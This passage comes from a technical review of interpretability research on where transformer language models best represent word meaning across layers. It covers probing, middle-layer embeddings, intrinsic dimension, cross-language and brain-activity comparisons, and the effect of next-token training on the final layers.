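Accuracy at the colon follows nearly the opposite pattern. The colon has no relevant meaning of its own, so any information about *bank* must have reached it through attention. Liu, Kong and colleagues say that accuracy there rises monotonically with depth. That can't be strictly true if layer 21 is the best, but accuracy clearly peaks much deeper at the colon than at the word. They found a similar rise at the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence, and they attribute the contrast to a shift from understanding the current word to predicting the next one.

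Information about a word's sense therefore peaks in an early layer at one position and in a late layer at another, within the same model. A decline at the word's own position does not mean that the model as a whole has lost this information.

Standardization improved accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points. It also moved the best layer from 6 to 11 for the word in a single sentence and from 28 to 21 for the colon. With 1,400 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so some of this movement may be noise. Even so, a peak in similarities without standardization is weak evidence about exactly which layer is best.

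In single sentences, Llama 2 scored 66.8 percent on nouns and 58.7 percent on verbs. Liu, Kong and colleagues attribute the gap to verbs needing context that often comes later. Repeating the sentence supplies that context and raised both scores, but the gap only shrank from 8.1 points to 7.1, so missing context doesn't seem to explain most of it.

BERT's late peak fits Tikhomirova and Wulff's raw R² results for encoders. The best BERT layer was still not the last one.

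Liu, Kong and colleagues tested only one decoder, but there is similar evidence from others. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Scott and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In these models, the states for two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together again by the final layers, even though the models' predictions kept diverging.

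The toolkit compares uses of one word in different subject areas, such as *current* in physics, economics and geography. All occurrences of the word start from the same embedding, so any later separation between the subject areas must come from context. The toolkit compares only two areas at a time because the standard measure of separation compares each point with the nearest other group, so a third group can change how distinct the first two appear.

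### Middle layers as text embeddings

Many applications need one vector for a whole text, for example to find similar documents. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested which layer provides the best one, using 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks involved classification, nine comparing the meanings of sentences, six clustering, four reranking (sorting candidate texts by relevance) and three classifying pairs of texts.

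In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for decoders, BERT and Mamba, a state-space model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

Each gain is the difference between the highest score from any layer and the last layer's score. Even if all layers were equally good, the highest of a dozen or more noisy scores would probably beat the last layer's score slightly. This could explain part of a 2-point gain, but is unlikely to explain a 16-point gain.

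To explain the strength of the middle layers, Skean and colleagues measured how widely a text's token states spread out. Let the rows of *Z* be these states, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the states' total squared length lies along one direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the version of entropy that they mostly use is

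$$S(Z)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens. If their states are equally long and perpendicular to each other, each direction has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Skean and colleagues interpret low entropy as compression.

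In Pythia, a family of decoders, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. In BERT it stays high, and in Mamba it varies less across layers than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers do well because they discard low-level noise but keep enough useful information. In support, they report that entropy and several related measures are strongly associated with task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M.

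This explanation doesn't fit BERT, whose intermediate layers also outperform its last one even though its entropy has no such dip. Strong compression therefore can't be necessary for good intermediate layers.

Entropy can also be low because the formula does not subtract the average state, so a direction shared by all tokens lowers the entropy whether or not the model has discarded anything. Li and Subramani's results showed that a few very large values dominate the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B without making inflection hard to read. Pythia's entropy dip may therefore largely reflect these values rather than the removal of noise.

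### Paraphrases and distractors with shared words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, designed a test in which shared words are misleading. It uses triplets of an original text, a paraphrase, and a distractor that resembles the original in wording but not in meaning. One triplet is:

- Original: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
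- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

They turn each text into one vector, either by averaging its token states or by taking the state of its last token, and scale the vector to length 1. The distance between two vectors is then

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

A layer succeeds on a triplet if the original *a* and the paraphrase *p* are closer to each other than either is to the distractor *x*:

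$$d(a,p)<\min\{d(a,x),\,d(p,x)\}$$

With invented similarities, the cupcake triplet might give these results:

| Pair | Lower layer: similarity | Lower layer: distance | Upper layer: similarity | Upper layer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Original and distractor | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

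The lower layer fails because 0.40 is greater than 0.32, while the upper layer succeeds because 0.32 is smaller than both 0.40 and 0.45. If each of the three distances were equally likely to be the smallest, the success rate would be one third.

This distractor is especially hard because it contains the same words as the original in a different order. Averaging the input embeddings ignores order, so the two texts have identical vectors at the input and the model always fails there. It can pass only after its layers have added information about who does what to whom.

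Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 triplets from SugarCrepe++ (a collection of image captions) and 125,000 triplets based on factual statements from CounterFact. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to produce text embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B.

Success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering when states were averaged, while with last-token states it stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they failed in many cases, especially on SugarCrepe++. The base and instruction-tuned versions performed similarly up to about the middle layers, after which the instruction-tuned ones improved faster.

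On CounterFact, averaging clearly worked better than using the last token, and one of the triplets shows a possible reason. The original is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The original and the distractor end in the same word, which could easily make their last-token states similar. An average also includes the name, which the original shares only with the paraphrase.

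The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where recognizing the name is often sufficient. They did poorly on captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation, such as "open pizza boxes" and "closed pizza boxes". Training for semantic similarity evidently does not remove the influence of shared words.

Word overlap also affects practical measures such as BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing contextual token vectors. When Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to write distractors full of misleading word overlap, BERTScore rated the distractors at least as highly as the real summaries in 64 percent of cases.

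They also ran MTEB tasks on every layer to see whether the weak middle region was limited to these adversarial tests. In the base and instruction-tuned models, scores on classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top. The embedding models' scores on these tasks stayed flat or improved slowly in the middle layers, then rose sharply. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not consistently in the final one. Clustering scores generally improved with depth, and reranking scores hardly changed.

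Finally, they trained linear probes to identify the input token from its state. Accuracy was highest in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, rose somewhat in later layers, and fell again near the end. Li and Subramani found a similar dip and partial recovery for word identity in Qwen2.5 7B.

Shared words thus distort the distance test most in roughly the same layers where probes identify individual words least accurately. This is possible because shared words can make the states of two texts similar even when a probe can't identify every word. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses the surface form in these layers before it has fully organized the meaning.

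### The dispute over the middle layers

The weak region that Rizwan and colleagues found lies at 40 to 60 percent of the depth. It covers the low-entropy layers and the start of the rise that follows. Skean and colleagues locate the best representations in roughly the same region, a conflict that Rizwan and colleagues point out.

The choice of tasks is unlikely to be the main cause. Of the 32 tasks in Skean and colleagues' study, 22 belong to types on which the newer study found a dip in performance in the middle layers. The other ten are clustering and reranking tasks, on which it found neither a dip nor a peak there.

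Pooling, the method of combining token states into one vector, can greatly affect the results. Llama 2 peaked in the early layers at the ambiguous word and in the late layers at the colon, so averaging over many positions may mix quite different profiles. But in the triplet tests, neither averaging nor using the last token produced a peak in the middle layers. Pooling might contribute to the dispute, but it doesn't explain it on its own.

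Word overlap probably explains some of the difference between the triplets and ordinary embedding tasks. Relying on shared words lowers a layer's score on the triplets but can raise it on a sentence-similarity task, because sentences with similar meanings often have words in common. Word overlap can't explain the whole difference, however, since the weak region also appeared on MTEB without the special distractors.

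The most plausible remaining explanation is that the studies used different models. Skean and colleagues' main comparison of architectures used Pythia 410M, Mamba 370M and BERT Base, although they also studied Llama 3 8B. The newer study used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, two of which had been trained to produce good text embeddings. That training could favour late layers, but the base versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 also gave their best results in late layers. Testing both sets of models with the same tasks and pooling would show whether the choice of models explains the difference.

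Low entropy looks like a poor explanation for either good intermediate layers or weak ones. BERT has good intermediate layers without a dip in entropy. KaLM uses full attention, as an encoder does, and its entropy also stays roughly constant with depth, yet Rizwan and colleagues found a similar weak region in its middle layers. The same caution applies to related measures such as intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the states really vary.

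The disagreement is also smaller than it appears from the headline claims. In Skean and colleagues' main comparison, "intermediate" means any layer before the last, so a model that performs best at 90 percent of its depth would count in favour of intermediate layers. Both sides accept that the final layer is not reliably the best choice for representing meaning, but they disagree about how far before it the best layer is.

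### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, directly measured how much the similarity between representations depends on the word rather than its sense. They took 407 ambiguous words from a corpus with human sense labels and compared four kinds of sentence pairs, in which the target words were the same or different and had the same or different meanings. For example, *bank* in a text about rivers and *bank* in a text about loans are the same word with different meanings, while *bank* and *shore* can be different words with the same meaning.

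Write $M_{ws}$ for the average similarity when the word and sense are both the same, $M_w$ when only the word is the same, $M_s$ when only the sense is the same, and $M_0$ when neither is. The word-identity ratio is

$$R=\frac{M_w-M_s}{M_{ws}-M_0}$$

If sharing a word adds *w* to the similarity, sharing a sense adds *s*, and the two effects are additive, the ratio *R* is (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*). It is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if both matter equally and −1 if only the sense matters. The word's share of the combined effect is (1 + *R*)/2, so even a ratio of 0.30 means the word accounts for 65 percent.

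Ait Hou and Hwa tested the assumption that the effects are additive and found it approximately correct. They measured the activations inside each feed-forward network, not the hidden states that most other studies use.

| Model | First layer | Just past halfway | Last layer | Word's share at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 65% |
| BERT Base | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 60% |
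| ELECTRA Base | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 63% |

The ratio falls between the first and last layers in all four models, as expected under the common view, but it never reaches zero. Two uses of the same word with different meanings remain more similar on average than two different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found this ordering in all nine models they tested, including Llama 2 70B.

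The ratio does not always decline steadily. ELECTRA's more than doubles in the second half of the model, perhaps because ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another model has substituted, a task for which the exact word matters. BERT's last value is less certain because, according to the paper's caption, BERT's ratio is lowest two layers earlier.

In Llama 2 13B, the ratio is 0.26 a quarter of the way through the layers, 0.48 halfway through and 0.26 at the end. The early low point roughly matches the layers where Liu, Kong and colleagues separated word senses best in the smaller Llama 2. The rise in the middle falls within the region where Rizwan and colleagues found shared words most misleading in other decoders. These matches are only suggestive, because the studies measured different things and Pythia 12B shows no comparably clear rise in the middle.

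The ratio compares the effect of the word with the effect of the sense, and both can shrink, so a falling ratio also doesn't mean that senses keep moving further apart. In Ait Hou and Hwa's data, all four kinds of pairs became less similar up to the middle layers and then partly converged again. A low ratio at the last layer is therefore compatible with the convergence of senses that Scott and colleagues reported.

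Much of the word's influence is concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2 and Pythia 1B, removing 20 directions (at most 1 percent of the total) reduced the advantage of a shared word over a shared meaning by 37 to 51 percent, and removing 50 reversed that advantage. Applying a similar correction to hidden states before the triplet test could show how much of the weakness in the middle layers comes from word identity.

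## Comparisons between layers, models, languages and brain recordings

Researchers can also study a layer without choosing a property to look for. They can compare its states with those of another layer or model, compare its states for a text and a translation of that text, or use its states to predict people's brain activity. If two very different systems treat the same sentences as similar, they are probably responding to something those sentences share.

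In decoders, this agreement tends to be strongest in the middle layers. In some comparisons, however, the last layer does better than would be expected if it simply lost information about meaning. Agreement between two systems can also reflect word forms as well as meanings.

### Intrinsic dimension and information imbalance

A coiled wire takes up three-dimensional space, but a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. Its intrinsic dimension is therefore 1. Similarly, the intrinsic dimension of a layer is the number of coordinates needed to describe its states within a small neighbourhood. Let $P(x,r)$ be the share of the data within distance *r* of a state *x*. The dimension at *x* is

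$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r}$$

On a flat surface, *P* grows with the square of *r*, so the dimension is 2.

A finite sample has no points at arbitrarily small distances, so researchers estimate the dimension from the distances between neighbours. If $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ are the distances from state *i* to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among *N* states, one common estimate is

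$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right]^{-1}$$

The distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours become more alike as the dimension rises. The estimated dimension is about 2 if the second neighbour is typically 65 percent further away than the first, and about 20 if it is only 5 percent further away.

Information imbalance measures how well neighbours in one set of states, *A*, predict neighbours in another, *B*. For each item *i*, let $n_A(i)$ be its nearest neighbour in *A*, and let $\text{rank}_B$ give that neighbour's position in the list of *i*'s neighbours in *B*, from nearest to furthest. Then

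$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{rank}_B\big(i,\,n_A(i)\big)$$

With 1,000 sentences and an average rank of 50, the imbalance is 0.1. A value near 0 means *A* predicts the neighbours in *B* almost perfectly, and a value near 1 means it does no better than chance.

The two directions can give different results. Suppose *A* arranges points by a number *x* and *B* arranges them by *x*². Points that are close in *A* are also close in *B*, but 3 and −3 coincide in *B* and are far apart in *A*. So *A* predicts *B* better than *B* predicts *A*.

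### A peak in dimension in five decoders

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. The five decoders have 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. They took 20-word sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus, and represented each sequence by the state of its last token. To reduce the influence of noise at very short distances, they estimated the dimension from more distant neighbours, typically the 32nd and 64th.

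The estimated dimension was in the tens at most layers, far below 4,096. In four models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer. The dimension stayed low at all layers when the words were in random order. Pythia developed its peak only during training. The peak therefore seems to depend on how a trained model processes coherent text.

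Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. Near the input, the last token's state mostly reflects that token alone, so sequences that end in the same word lie close together. By the peak, the model groups them differently.

The models' representations were also similar to each other at the peak. Where the peaks of two models overlapped, the imbalance between them was often below 0.1, meaning that a nearest neighbour in one model was on average among the closest 5 percent in the other. Low values also occurred outside the peaks. The representations of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted those of the other models better than the other models' representations predicted theirs.

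Probes on five of the ten sentence tasks from the early BERT studies helped Cheng and colleagues show what had changed. Information about sentence length declined through the peak. Scores for identifying a word in the sentence fell early and then tended to rise again after the peak. Accuracy on three tasks of detecting corrupted sentences reached roughly its highest level during the peak and then stayed fairly constant. Classifiers for toxic comments and film review sentiment followed the same pattern.

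These results suggest that such information first becomes easy to read at the peak, and they show little loss of it in later layers. But a probe might solve the corrupted-sentence tasks by detecting signs that the text is improbable under the model, without any information about its meaning.

Cheng and colleagues left out the tasks on tense and number because probes scored near the maximum at every layer. They suspected that the probes were using accidental cues in the data, but the high scores are also consistent with Li and Subramani's finding that probes recover inflection about equally well at every layer.

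After the peak, the first layer again became a better predictor of the current layer, and successive layers predicted the last layer increasingly well. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a return to surface-level processing in preparation for the next token. Of these two changes, only the one relative to the first layer supports this interpretation, because layers must eventually become similar to the last layer as they approach it. The renewed rise in word identification also supports it.

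Models with earlier peaks tended to be better at predicting the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. The correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and corpus, but these include only five models. OPT's unusually late peak could account for much of the correlation.

### Meaning at the peak or after it

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) had instead placed semantic content in the low-dimensional region after the peak. Most of their evidence came from models of proteins and images. They measured semantic content as the share of an item's 10 or 30 nearest neighbours with the same label.

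For proteins, the label was a family relationship that is hard to recognize from the amino acid sequence. The share of matching neighbours rose as the dimension fell, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau after the peak, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. The protein models were encoders trained to restore masked amino acids, so a large decline in late layers can also occur in models that don't predict the next token. In image models trained to predict the next pixel, the share of matching neighbours was highest at about 40 percent of the depth, where the larger models had a dip in dimension.

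The evidence for language was preliminary, since it came from one dataset and covered one property. In Llama 2 70B, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in dimension across the layers, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the low point between the first two peaks.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of the disagreement. They trained probes on the last token, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and compared nearest neighbours. Using probes rather than nearest neighbours could matter a great deal, because a probe can detect the sentiment of a film review even when the distances between reviews depend mostly on topic and style. If differences in topic and style shrink in later layers, reviews with the same sentiment become neighbours.

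Both findings could then be correct. Meaning would become readable at the peak but dominate the distances only after it. The probe results fit this account because scores stayed high after the peak.

### Does the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these curves cannot show the true intrinsic dimension, because it cannot increase from one layer to the next. Their proof relies on the fact that most network layers stretch distances by at most some fixed factor *L*. Every point within distance *r* of a state *x* therefore ends up within distance *Lr* of the new state *f*(*x*):

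$$P_{\text{new}}(f(x),\,Lr)\ \ge\ P_{\text{old}}(x,\,r)$$

The new state *f*(*x*) has at least as many neighbours within the rescaled distance as *x* had within the original distance. As *r* shrinks, the effect of the constant *L* disappears, so the dimension at *f*(*x*) can be no higher than at *x*. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer applied the usual estimators to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers. They also show that the estimates fall far below the true value when the dimension is high.

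The proof does not quite cover the last-token states used for language models. A layer computes the last token's new state from the states at all positions, so that state can gain variation it did not have before. A simpler reason to doubt the literal interpretation for text is that only finitely many 20-word sequences exist, and a finite set of points has an intrinsic dimension of 0 at every layer.

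The estimates must therefore describe how the sampled states are spaced, not how many coordinates they need. The peak is reproducible and coincides with changes in the probe scores, but it is weak evidence that a model expands its representation and then compresses it. Information imbalance avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of neighbours.

### Translations of the same sentence

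Two models that process the same English text can represent it similarly simply because the words are identical. Comparing translations reduces this problem. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) used between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs from novels, matching English with one of six other languages. It measured whether sentences whose representations are neighbours in English have translations that are also neighbours in the other language, such as Italian.

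In DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, the English and translated sentences predicted each other best in the central layers. Qwen3-8B and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had similar profiles. The larger Llama models gave better predictions, especially in the inner layers. When Acevedo and colleagues paired the sentences with the wrong translations, the imbalance was about 1 at every layer, so the result depends on the sentences matching.

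The best layers form a broad region. In DeepSeek-V3, the imbalance was lowest near the middle but remained very low between about 60 and 90 percent of the model's depth, a range that includes half of the layers classed here as late.

Averaging the states of the last 20 tokens worked much better than using the last token alone, so the information shared with the translation is evidently spread over many positions. Examining only the last token could therefore underestimate how much of this information a layer contains.

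In the last quarter of DeepSeek-V3's layers, English representations predicted those of the other languages better than the reverse, while in the middle layers the two directions were about equal. Hungarian showed the same pattern across layers, but with weaker agreement. Acevedo and colleagues also compared English with 12 languages in Qwen3-8B and found better agreement for languages with more content on the web. The correlation between the amount of web content and the imbalance, which is lower when agreement is better, was −0.86 without Chinese and −0.56 with it. They excluded Chinese because they considered the estimate of its web content unrealistically low, but they decided this after it appeared as an outlier.

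### When the last layer is the better predictor

Acevedo and colleagues also found that within both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, late layers predicted early layers much better than early layers predicted late ones for the same English sentences. The last layer was again more informative than earlier layers when Llama 3 processed English and DeepSeek-V3 processed Hungarian translations. Central layers were still the best predictors overall.

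This counts against the idea that the last layer discards what the middle layers have computed. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the last layer combines concrete information about tokens with meaning extracted earlier. An early layer would then be easy to predict from the last, because both contain information about tokens, but it would lack the context needed to predict the last layer.

Averaging may strengthen this effect. If each late state mostly reflects the next token, the average over 20 positions reflects nearly the same 20 words as the average of their input embeddings. Shared words are less likely to explain the result for Hungarian and English. Neither result shows that the last layer contains as much meaning as the middle ones, since an asymmetry only compares two directions of prediction. At equal depth, translations agree less at the last layer than in the middle, but more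 than at the first.

Acevedo and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3's states for photo captions with the states of DinoV2, an image encoder, for the photos. They used only DinoV2's final layer, which is meant to serve as input for other tasks, and varied the layer of DeepSeek-V3. The imbalance levelled off after about 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's depth, so the layers beyond that point retained about the same amount of the information that captions share with photos.

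Of the two image models in the study, DinoV2 matched photos of the same kind of object best at its last layer. Image GPT, which predicts the next pixel, matched them best at about 42 percent of its depth and was much worse by the end. This suggests that the training objective affects where such information is strongest, although the two models also differ in other ways.

### Predicting brain activity from each layer

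Comparisons with the brain usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain, called voxels, as an indirect sign of neural activity. A person reads or listens to a text, and a language model processes the same text. For each layer, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts a voxel's activity from that layer's states. They test the regression on new text and report the correlation between predicted and measured activity, often called the brain score. Because blood oxygen responds slowly, many studies allow for delays of several seconds.

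López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which used this method. They conclude that intermediate layers generally predict brain activity best, as Toneva and Wehbe had first reported in 2019. Some of the results they cover show how much the best depth varies:

| Model | Layers that predict brain activity best |
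|---|---|
| BERT and GPT-2 | Middle |
| LLaMA | Relatively early, with a slow decline afterwards |
| OPT | About three quarters of the way through |
| mPLUG-Owl, which processes text and images | Late |
| Encoder of Whisper, a speech model | Prediction improves steadily with depth |

For text models, these results are stronger evidence that intermediate layers outperform the final layer than that the exact middle layer is best. They do not establish how large the advantage over the final layer is. López-Cardona and colleagues give no overall estimate and advise treating effects of depth as qualitative because the studies use different data and methods. They mention an improvement of up to 16 percent, but this is Skean and colleagues' result for text embeddings, not brain scores.

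The contrast between LLaMA and OPT resembles the one in Cheng and colleagues' results, where intrinsic dimension also peaked later in OPT. Antonello and Cheng found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better.

A regression may do better when a layer's states vary along more directions, simply because it has more patterns to use. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing models of different sizes. After they accounted for what untrained models with equally long vectors could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Layers within one model normally have vectors of the same length, but their states can still vary along different numbers of directions. A study of the middle-layer advantage would need to control for this difference.

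### Shared content and meaning

Similarity between two models' representations can reflect which words a text contains as well as what it means. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B processed the same English sentences, their representations were very similar in the first layers, where the states mostly reflect individual tokens. Acevedo and colleagues attribute this to similar word embeddings.

Translation removes much, but not all, of the shared wording. Sentences from the same novel may mention the same character, whose name often stays the same in both languages, and may also be similar in length or style. A caption and a photo share no words, so their agreement is stronger evidence of shared content about the world, though it might reflect little more than which objects are present, not how they are related.

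Brain scores have the same ambiguity, because a person's brain response to a text depends on its word lengths, word frequencies and sounds as well as its meaning. Researchers can test for this by predicting brain activity from simpler features and then checking whether the model explains the remaining activity. Merlin and Toneva found that GPT-2 still predicted activity in language regions after they accounted for word-level information and next-word prediction. Kauf and colleagues attribute GPT-2 XL's similarity to activity in the brain's language network mainly to word meanings rather than syntax. Both results make shared meaning a more plausible explanation for brain scores, but neither shows that it gives the middle layers their advantage.

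Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for voxels that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. Seventeen people saw 180 concepts, such as *bird*, in sentences, in clouds of related words and as pictures. A voxel's semantic consistency is the average of three correlations:

$$C=\tfrac{1}{3}\left[r(\beta_S,\beta_P)+r(\beta_S,\beta_{WC})+r(\beta_{WC},\beta_P)\right]$$

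Here $\beta_S$, $\beta_P$ and $\beta_{WC}$ contain the voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts presented as sentences, pictures and word clouds, respectively. A voxel scores highly if the same concepts produce strong responses in all three formats.

Fifteen models predicted activity better in brain areas whose voxels responded more consistently to concepts. Across 360 areas, the correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures. The correlation was low for pictures because vision-language models also accurately predicted activity in parts of the visual cortex that did not respond consistently to concepts. Their accuracy there probably reflects what the pictures looked like.

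The results for the consistent areas may also be confounded, because the concept word appeared with every picture and was highlighted in the sentences and word clouds. A voxel that responded to the printed word *bird* could therefore seem to respond to the concept. This is plausible because one of the three regions that Ryskina and colleagues selected lies next to an area involved in recognizing written words. They also report only each model's best layer, so we cannot tell from the study whether the match with these regions weakens in the later layers.

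## How predicting the next token changes the last layers

In decoders, word meaning usually becomes harder to read in the last layers. The most common explanation is that these layers prepare to predict the next token, which no longer requires the current word to be readable. Liu, Kong and colleagues explained their Llama 2 results this way, and Bogdan and Cheng and colleagues proposed similar accounts. The experiments broadly support this explanation, but the evidence that next-token information appears is clearer than the evidence that the current word's meaning is lost.

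### Which parts of a model use each state

After the last layer, a decoder computes the probability of each possible next token *v* from the state at position *t*:

$$p(x_{t+1}=v\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_t^{(L)})\big)_v$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm rescales the state. Training lowers the sum of the errors $\mathcal{L}_t=-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ over all positions.

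The final state affects only one of these errors. Attention works inside the layers, and no layer follows the last one, so no other position can use the final state. Earlier states feed into attention at later positions as well:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_t^{(L)}}=0\ \text{ for all } s\neq t,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\ \text{can be non-zero for all } s\ge t \text{ if } \ell<L$$

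*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) describes a token's state as having two roles, predicting the output and preserving information that other tokens' states need. A decoder's final-layer state only has to predict the output.

In "She walked the dog home," the state at *walked* starts as the word's embedding. Attention can then add that the subject is *she*, but not that there is a dog, because the dog comes later. At *dog*, attention can use the state at *walked* to work out that the dog is what she walked. Each layer's attention uses the output of the layer below, so keeping *walked* available is useful in every layer's output except the last. The last layer's output at *walked* goes only to the unembedding, which has to give high scores to continuations such as *the*, *to* and *home*. If *strolled* made exactly the same continuations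 likely, giving both words the same final state would not make the predictions worse.

The final state should still contain some meaning. *Barked* is likelier after "the dog" than after "the invoice", so the final state at *dog* has to reflect something about dogs. The training objective directly favors keeping only the information that helps predict the next token.

### Why old content might stay anyway

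Information stays in the residual stream by default, even when later layers have no use for it, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) cites nine studies of how language models use their depth and concludes from them that many layers are redundant or change the hidden states only incrementally. Such changes would leave most of the old content in place.

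A late layer could make information about the current word harder to read by cancelling it or by outweighing it. Suppose that part of a state identifies *walked* and has length 5, and a late layer adds a perpendicular part of length 20 that encodes the predicted token. If two occurrences of *walked* have unrelated predictions, the cosine similarity between their states falls from 1 to 25/425, or about 0.06. A distance test would then fail, but a linear probe could still succeed. If the layer instead subtracted the part that identifies *walked*, both methods would fail.

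Training provides some pressure to cancel content left over from earlier layers. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a state has dimensions, so leftover content in almost any direction will change some of the next-token scores. The pressure should be greatest in models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. If the embedding of *walked* survived unchanged in such a model, it would raise the score for *walked* as the next token, even though texts rarely repeat a word immediately.

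In Li and Subramani's results, a linear probe identifies the dictionary word at the last layer 53 percent of the time in GPT-2 Small, which ties its embeddings, and 75 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. This fits the idea, but it's weak evidence because the two models also differ in size and training data.

### One architecture, three objectives

If the training objective causes the late decline, changing the objective should change the depth profile. Voita and colleagues tested this with three six-layer transformers that had the same architecture, data and starting weights. They trained one to predict the next token, one to restore masked tokens and one to translate.

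The translation results cover only the encoder. A separate decoder attends to the encoder's final states, so even the encoder's last layer has to preserve information that the decoder needs. This makes the translation encoder a good control for the argument that predicting the next token changes the final state.

To measure how strongly the states reflect the current token, Voita and colleagues collected five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token.

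| Objective | Information about the current token, from first layer to last |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Falls steadily |
| Translate | Falls much less sharply |
| Restore masked tokens | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

In the next-token model, information about the next token rose as information about the current one fell. Syntactic information changed in a similar way. A word's detailed syntactic category has one part that concerns the words to its left and another that concerns the words to its right. Information about the left part built up in the lower layers, then faded as information about the right part increased.

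This is the cleanest evidence that the training objective matters, since little else differed between the models. The patterns held for two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different starting weights. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the measure depends on clusters, which reflect whatever dominates the distances between states. The curve may therefore fall because new content outweighs the current token in those distances. The token is still recoverable, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a decoder's state almost surely identifies its whole prompt.

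### Word meaning before and after the word appears

The experiments with different objectives tracked only which token was present. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, looked at meaning in a 24-layer GPT-2. For each target word, they collected up to 500 sentences and averaged the model's states at each of two positions. In "She peeled an apple", these are *apple* and the *an* before it, where the model has to predict *apple* without having seen it.

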